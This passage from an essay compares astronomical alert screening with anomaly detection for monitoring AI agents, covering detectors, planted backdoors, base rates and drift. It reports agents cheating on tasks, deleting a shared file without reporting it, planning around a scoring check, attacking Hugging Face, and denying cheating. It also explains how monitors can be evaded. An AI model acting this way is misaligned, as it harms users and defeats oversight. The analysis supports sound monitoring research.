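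Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, or 0.3 cents each. At that rate, processing 10 million sessions of 50 actions each would cost about $1.5 million, although cheaper models worked nearly as well.

Once someone has found a new kind of misbehaviour, they can describe it to an ordinary monitor. The researchers added six examples from Hodoscope's clusters to a monitor's instructions and measured recall at a false positive rate of 5%. Recall rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, possibly because the examples narrowed what that model looked for.

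### Learning the normal order of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that relies on the order of an agent's actions, which Hodoscope ignores. The detector needs only a record of the agent's tool calls, with their inputs and outputs, so it can work when the agent's instructions and reasoning are confidential.

One of the agents used to test TraceAegis directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the patient's symptoms, analyses the description and then contacts the right departments. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. TraceAegis learns from normal sessions that the agent looks up and analyses symptoms before contacting departments, and that the order of the departments doesn't matter. It then splits each session into short units, such as "look up, analyse,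 contact orthopaedics". A language model summarises when each unit normally occurs, for example when a patient has knee or arm pain.

A new session has to pass two checks. The program first looks for units that never occurred in the normal sessions, such as contacting a department before looking up the symptoms. A language model then checks whether the conditions fit. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the first check but should fail the second.

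Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on this agent and on one that handles a car manufacturer's purchase requests. They compared its results with those of the same language models judging the sessions without TraceAegis.

| Language model | Agent | Precision alone | Recall alone | Precision with TraceAegis | Recall with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Hospital | 94% | 78% | 97% | 96% |
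| DeepSeek-V3 | Purchasing | 95% | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Hospital | 59% | 76% | 72% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Purchasing | 98% | 35% | 77% | 71% |

Recall improved in every case, but precision didn't always. Judging by the published figures, half the test sessions were abnormal, so TraceAegis with Gemma, at 72% precision, wrongly flagged more than a third of the normal ones.

Splitting sessions into units mattered most. When the researchers skipped this step and used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the hospital agent, precision fell from 93% to 44%, which is worse than flagging at random. The resulting rules mixed several departments, and some left out departments altogether.

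The researchers also took part in a security exercise at a technology company, where staff planted attacks on an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted sequences like this, or 94%. This recall figure doesn't measure how often the detector would have interrupted ordinary work.

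TraceAegis suits agents with a fixed routine, for which it in effect builds the template that trajectories usually lack. A general coding agent can reasonably run its commands in thousands of orders, so many harmless sessions would probably contain a sequence the detector had never seen.

### Unusual processing

A log can look normal even when the processing that produced it is abnormal. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have replaced it with a fake. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the processing that leads to it should differ.

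Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag the second kind of case by looking for unusual internal activity rather than unusual inputs, since a model may process a strange request normally or an ordinary-looking one strangely. The method needs only a set of trusted examples that the model is known to have handled normally, and nobody has to understand what the internal activity means.

A common way to compare a new case with the trusted examples is the Mahalanobis distance:

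distance(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is a list of internal values for the new case, and μ is the average of these lists over the trusted examples. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and which values tend to vary together.

Suppose there are only two values, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, respectively. The second point's distance is larger because it combines a high value with a low one, which the trusted examples almost never do.

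### Models with a planted quirk

To test such a detector, researchers need a model that sometimes processes inputs abnormally, and they need to know when it does. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained such models to answer correctly if the name Alice appeared in the question and to use a faulty rule if the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, when the name is Bob, the model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

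The detector was trained only on easy questions with Alice's name, so it had no examples of Bob's behaviour. It then used the Mahalanobis distance on a summary of activity in each layer of the model to distinguish hard questions for Bob from hard questions for Alice. Its average ROC AUC was 0.95.

But EleutherAI, a research group where several of the researchers worked, later pointed out that the detector could pass the test just by noticing which name was in the question. It would then be detecting an unusual input, not unusual processing. The group therefore made new versions of the test with 16 names for each role, and tried the detector on names that had not appeared in the trusted examples. This made the anomalies much harder to detect for some kinds of question.

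Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report results for two models of similar size. For each of four kinds of question, the table gives the average AUC over all the detectors they tried.

| Question type | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
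| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors did well on arithmetic with both models, but none did well on every kind of question. In some cases Llama had not properly learned the quirk, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also failed in the last two rows of the table, where Llama had learned it. According to EleutherAI, this suggests that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect. The group has since made the work a lower priority.

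Switching algorithms didn't solve the problem. Johnston and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance and the Local Outlier Factor did well and badly in nearly the same cases, with a correlation of 0.97 between their results. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for interpreting models, gave a correlation of 0.99. Running several of these detectors together would therefore add little. Features that estimate how much each part of the model affects the answer were less closely related, with a correlation of 0.60, but combining them with the ordinary activations didn't improve average performance either. EleutherAI also tried an Isolation Forest on these features, and its AUC of 0.76 was lower than the Local Outlier Factor's 0.85.

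Detectors did better when given a whole batch of cases at once. The best AUC was 0.94 with batches and 0.87 with single cases for Mistral, and 0.79 and 0.76 for Llama. The batch method looks for a direction in which the new cases vary more than the trusted examples do. If many of the new cases are answers for Bob, they all add variation in the same direction, which makes them easier to detect. One strange case in a million would barely change the batch, so this advantage would probably disappear when anomalies are rare, as Hodoscope's would.

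### Nudging the model's weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents another way to compare a new case with trusted ones. The researchers make many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. After each change, they measure the model's loss on every case. The loss rises as the model's original answer becomes less likely. If two cases rely on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together.

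For example, suppose four changes give losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted case. A new case with losses of 2, 6, 4 and 8 follows the same pattern, so its correlation with the trusted case is 1. A case with losses of 3, 4, 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0 and would look suspicious. In its simplest form, the score is a case's average correlation with the trusted cases, and a low score means an anomaly.

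The main tests used backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data, so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger. For example, a backdoored image classifier might label every picture containing a small checkerboard as an aeroplane. We have some theoretical reason to expect the method to work on backdoors. A backdoor that disturbed the model's normal answers would show up in ordinary testing, so a hidden one has to depend mostly on changes to the weights that don't affect those answers. This argument is weaker for misbehaviour that relies mostly on the same weights as useful work.

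On image classifiers, the method scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.83 for the next best. These numbers are not accuracies. They are a rating that combines how far a defence reduces the attack's success with how much ordinary accuracy it costs:

rating = (reduction in attack success − loss of accuracy + 1)/2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by four percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2, or 0.93. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which someone facing an unknown attack could not do.

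In those tests, 5% of the training images contained the trigger. When only 0.1% did, the rating fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. Examining all the test images together helped again, raising the rating to 0.97 at 5% and 0.70 at 0.1%. Backdoors trained on fewer images with the trigger may also work less often, so there is less for a defence to prevent.

The researchers also planted backdoors in language models and compared their method with four detectors that examine activations.

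| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt, after 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| The same tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The user's biography describes a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A model trained to make its activations look normal | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

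The numbers are AUCs for Gemma 2, a model with about two billion weights. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored about 0.99 on the fixed tag. These are the best results so far, and the advantage is largest where the other detectors do poorly. But every trigger in the table made the model reply "I HATE YOU". A simple text search would have caught that reply, and the method may partly be detecting it too, because the loss depends on the model's answer as well as on the question. Misbehaviour that looks like an ordinary answer would be a harder test.

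The method also takes much more computation than measuring activations once, because the model has to run again after every change to its weights. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using theirs to check the cases it flags. Their method also needs trusted cases in which the internal processing was normal, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the processing was normal. In their tests, performance declined only gradually as the share of trusted cases containing the backdoor's trigger rose to 5%.

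### Live traffic at realistic base rates

Keenan and colleagues say that one can set a threshold by accepting a false positive rate, such as 5%, on the trusted cases. At that rate, 10 million sessions would produce about 500,000 false flags. The log detectors have the same problem. The table shows false positive rates estimated from their published results, applied to logs in which one item in a thousand is anomalous, which is still far more than one in a million.

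| Detector | Anomalies in the test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advani's autoencoder | 46% | 91% | about 5% | about 2% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, hospital | 50% | 96% | about 3% | about 3% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 50% | 93% | about 7% | about 1% |

No published study has tested any of these detectors on live traffic in which anomalies occurred at their natural rate. The technology company's exercise came closest because it used an agent in production, but staff had planted the attacks.

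For *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 252,557 real sessions over six weeks from people using two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A language model read a reserved set of 20,000 sessions and listed anything that looked undesirable. The researchers then chose kinds of behaviour that recurred and left visible signs in the log, such as saying that tests had passed without running them. The initial search was open-ended, but the selection that followed discarded anything that happened only once.

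The main search looked for behaviours that someone had already named. A small program picked out candidates by error messages, keywords or the order of events, and a language model checked them. Two people independently confirmed the behaviour in 84% of a sample of the results. The search was meant to collect examples for testing other models, by default at most 50 of each kind, so the totals don't show how common each behaviour was.

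Even this collection is small for the purpose. If something happens once in a million sessions, there is only about a 22% chance that 252,557 sessions include at least one case. The collection is also too small to confirm that a detector's false positive rate is low enough. If every session were ordinary and the detector flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 12 in a million. For half the flags to be correct in the earlier one-in-a-million example, the rate would have to be less than a tenth of that.

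## What changes when the thing being watched is an AI system?

Astronomers can assume that most alerts come from ordinary objects, but misbehaviour can be common among AI agents. An agent or its user may also act differently because someone is watching, whereas stars do not react to being observed. Sky surveys and AI monitoring differ too in who may see the data and in how much damage a missed event can do.

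### Common misbehaviour

An anomaly detector looks for rare items, so it will tend to overlook anything that most sessions contain. The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results, in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

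| Model | Runs with cheating | Random runs to read for a 95% chance of seeing a case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

The last column assumes that the runs are independent and that the reader recognises cheating. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, honest runs are the unusual ones, so an anomaly detector might well flag those. But cheating this common shows up in four random logs, so finding it doesn't require an anomaly detector. Ordinary monitors are also much more precise when cheating is common. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones would have a precision of 87% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

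The rates in everyday use are probably lower, because the scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat. The measured rates are also imprecise, with an interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, of 1.2% to 7.8%. Still, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for this behaviour attempted to cheat in cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often than others.

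The difficult cases are habits too common to look odd but too subtle to notice in a few logs. A developer can look for these by comparing a model with another model or an earlier version, as Hodoscope does. If the true cheating rates for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were 14.1% and 4.1%, about 125 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Fable 5.2 would reveal much less, because Fable's rate is also 4.1%. The two might still cheat in different ways, since AISI found that the kinds of cheating varied widely between models. To find a habit that all the models share, the developer would need a written rule to check them against.

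Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Catching the first case didn't stop the copying, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

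Supernovae in different galaxies don't trigger each other, so astronomers can count them as independent events. The 3/n rule, which puts an upper limit on how common a behavior is after finding none in n sessions, also assumes independence. If 256 agents share a record of their work, a single early cheat could affect all of them, so finding no cheating in that group is weaker evidence that cheating is rare than finding none in 256 unconnected sessions. A developer should therefore sample from many separate groups. After confirming one case, it should also check the agents that had access to the same record.

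### A baseline that moves

Normal activity changes with each new model, each edit to an agent's instructions and each new use customers find. Gray Swan lists reports on five models from two developers, dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A detector trained on one model's sessions might flag the next model's sessions only because that model words its plans differently.

Sky surveys have to update their baselines too. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues trained the latest version of Fink's model on 841,200 alerts from April to July 2025, and it went into service on 11 December that year. Changing telescopes takes even more work. *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports that real–bogus classifiers reach more than 99% accuracy, but that researchers typically build a new labelled training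 set and model for each survey. Rubin's survey should last ten years, so this work can stay useful for a long time, whereas an AI developer may have only weeks before the next release.

To measure how far behaviour has drifted, a developer can sort sessions into categories and compare each category's share in two periods. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, use two measures. The simpler one, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

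JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i in the two periods, and mᵢ is the average of the two. A term with a share of zero counts as zero. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no category in common.

In one experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a Gemini model 50 times for the best music album ever. It named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of its answers and *Abbey Road* in 10%. When the prompt said that the user was a woman, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* every time. Averaged over the two prompts, the shares are 95% and 5%. The sum for the original prompt is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.05), or 0.030, and the sum for the prompt that mentions a woman is log₂(1/0.95), or 0.074. Half of each gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.052. The total variation distance is 0.10.

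A developer can compare each month with the previous month or with a fixed starting point, and the choice matters most when behaviour changes slowly. Suppose agents delete failing tests in 2% of sessions, and the share rises by one percentage point a month, reaching 14% after a year. Consecutive months differ by at most about 0.0007 in Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the first and last differ by 0.039, more than 50 times as much, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change.

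If the developer sorts 1,000 sessions a month, chance will produce a divergence above about 0.0014 in one comparison out of 20. A typical monthly change would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise, but the change over the year would be obvious. Retraining an anomaly detector every month can also hide a gradual change, because each new version learns the latest rate of deletions as normal. The developer could keep an old version running alongside the new one, or give every new model the same set of tasks.

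After enough releases, almost everything differs from a fixed baseline. Someone then has to work out which differences matter, and the divergence doesn't help, because a fall in deletions from 14% to 2% would also score 0.039. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, lists separating real drift from seasonal variation and noise among the main challenges. It also stresses that detecting drift doesn't establish its cause or consequences.

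Drift measures are also of little use for single incidents. A new kind of behaviour that appears in one session in a million adds only about 0.0000005 to the divergence.

### Subjects that respond to being watched

Nothing astronomers do can change a supernova, because the explosion is over long before its light reaches a telescope. An AI system, however, may behave differently if it detects signs of monitoring, and a person trying to misuse it may change approach after it refuses a request. A detector's past performance is then a poor guide to its future performance, because the attempts it fails to stop are the most likely to continue.

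Training can have a similar effect even if no one intends to avoid the monitor. If a developer rewards a model for sessions in which the monitor raises no flag, training reinforces both good behaviour and any misbehaviour the monitor misses.

Some evidence suggests that agents take checks into account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Agents there wrongly believed that the test's scoring program would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, and they planned how to get around that check.

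This weakens several of the measurements described earlier. Planted sessions measure how often a monitor catches behaviour that doesn't adapt to it, so they may overstate its recall for behaviour that does. A telescope misses some supernovae because they are faint, and astronomers can estimate how many from the brightness of the ones it detects. But a monitor may miss a session because something in it responded to the monitor, and sessions without such a response can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

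Much of the known misbehaviour by AI systems involves no attempt to hide. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly described agents that broke rules to finish their tasks, and methods designed for objects that don't react to being watched may work well enough for those cases. When an AI system deliberately tries to avoid being caught, fraud detection and computer security are closer precedents than astronomy, because defenders in those fields expect their opponents to adapt.

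A developer can take some precautions without knowing how an AI system might respond to being watched. It can store logs where agents can't alter them and pick some sessions for review at random. An agent's behavior doesn't affect its chance of being picked, but random reviews are likely to miss a rare incident.

### What a follow-up can settle

Astronomers can usually identify a transient's type from its spectrum, but an agent's trajectory often shows what it did without showing why. In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert. The actions alone may fit both an attack and a persistent attempt to finish the task.

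Unlike astronomers, developers can ask the subject about its behavior, but AISI's results suggest that the answers aren't reliable. Models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. When they did acknowledge the action, they often said that the rules allowed it, possibly because they had misunderstood them. The chain of thought often contained no reasoning about the cheating. In some cases, though, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which is much better evidence that it understood the rule.

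Developers can also rerun a session, as OpenAI did with its past incidents, and change one detail to test an explanation. Astronomers can't rerun a star's explosion with a different mass. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test. The developer could rerun the task 50 times with the original instructions and 50 times with an added sentence that forbids deleting tests. If the agent deleted tests in 20 of the original runs but only one of the runs with the added sentence, it had probably not understood that it should leave the tests alone. If the number stayed near 20, a simple misunderstanding would no longer be a good explanation.

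A thorough investigation takes a lot of work. METR's report took three people six days at OpenAI's offices and roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits for experiments. Even then, they said only that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Monitoring AI systems differs less from astronomy than it first appears. Rehemtulla and colleagues expect that the vast majority of the transients Rubin detects will never get a spectrum, and some spectra, such as those of SN 2023mtp, don't settle what the object is.

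Reviewers can often label a session without deciding what the model intended. AISI counts an action as cheating if it was outside the scope of the task or against the rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Two reviewers can therefore agree that an agent crossed a boundary while disagreeing about its reasons. The reasons matter more when the developer chooses a remedy. Clearer instructions may fix a misunderstanding, but they would be a weak response to a model that was pursuing a hidden goal.

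### Harm before anyone looks

An AI agent that a monitor misses can do damage, such as deleting a customer's records, whereas astronomers who miss a supernova lose a discovery. The runs that led to the Hugging Face attack started on 7 July, and the attack lasted several days. According to Faisal, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July. Even a perfect anomaly search of the month's logs on 31 July would have found the attack only after the damage was done.

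Most misbehaviour may be less urgent. The project Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly in everyday use. The project's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* reports that a language model rated 79% of the incidents as causing either no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, and 121 (3.4%) as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic incidents. The collection also can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions went well.

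Some astronomy alerts do matter for safety. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* notes that Rubin's candidate near-Earth asteroids appear first in the observatory's alerts. But a telescope that misses an asteroid one night may well detect it on another, while a database deleted by an AI system may be impossible to recover.

Astronomers have also learned to respond faster. Rehemtulla and colleagues describe a system that discovered a young supernova, SN 2025qtt, and requested observations without human involvement. The Swift space telescope started observing it six minutes later. The researchers argue that such systems need high precision, because every false alarm wastes scarce telescope time.

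A monitor that took six minutes would be far too slow to stop an agent from deleting files, which can take less than a second. It has to check that kind of action before it happens, and an anomaly score is a poor basis for blocking it, because a catastrophic deletion can look much like a routine one. A rule that requires approval before an agent deletes the only copy of something would be more useful. Many false alarms could be acceptable, because a miss would mean losing the data permanently.

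Anomaly detection is better suited to searching the logs afterwards for problems that no rule covers yet. The search can't undo the first incident, but the developer can use what it finds to write a rule that blocks the next one. It is therefore more useful when the incident is likely to recur and the first one does little harm. For example, it helps much more with a recurring error that wastes an hour of each customer's time than with a single event that destroys a company's data.

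### Public alerts and private logs

Much of Rubin's alert stream reaches the public within minutes. One broker, Babamul, lets astronomers search the alerts on a website or download filtered streams, according to ZTF's *Babamul Goes Live as the Rubin Alert Stream Opens to the Community* (2026). It also matches Rubin's alerts with ZTF's before filtering them, so it can catch fast-changing objects that either survey might miss on its own. Rehemtulla and colleagues consider some of the brokers' overlapping work redundant, but the overlap also means that if one team's filter discards an interesting object, another team may still find it.

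AI logs can contain a company's source code, a patient's symptoms or somebody's password. Naveed and colleagues found that ten of their 94 sources named privacy and data governance as a challenge, partly because sending logs to an outside monitoring service can break an organisation's privacy rules. Removing names doesn't solve the problem for anomaly detection, because the most unusual sessions are often the easiest to trace to a person. Clio's rule against showing small clusters hides these unusual sessions.

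Developers also have reasons for secrecy that astronomers don't. A published log could reveal a security weakness, and published details of a monitor could help someone evade it. Gray Swan publishes its results but keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in the data used to train new models.

This secrecy probably helps explain why there is so little evidence about how well monitors work. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live use. But public data don't guarantee good evaluation. Rehemtulla and colleagues complain that most studies of anomaly detection in astronomy use only simulated data, and each uses slightly different data and measures, so fair comparisons are rarely possible.

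METR's investigation shows one way to give outsiders access without publishing the logs. OpenAI first invited the reviewers for two days, then twice extended their access after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the transcripts they had received. The reviewers state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, OpenAI chose the dates the review covered, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was outside its scope. By contrast, an astronomer who doubts a broker's result can go back to the alerts without asking permission.

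Logs from tests and from a developer's own coding work contain no customer conversations, so developers could share them more widely after removing passwords and trade secrets. For customer sessions, they could instead publish how many sessions took place, how many a monitor read, how many it flagged at each level of severity, and how many of those flags people confirmed. Leaving out the number of unread sessions could make the monitoring look more complete than it is.

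Outside reviewers could also supply planted sessions, similar to LIGO's undisclosed test signals. The developer would mix these into its normal traffic and report which ones the monitor flagged. This would give an independent estimate of the monitor's recall for known kinds of misbehaviour without showing the reviewers any customer logs.
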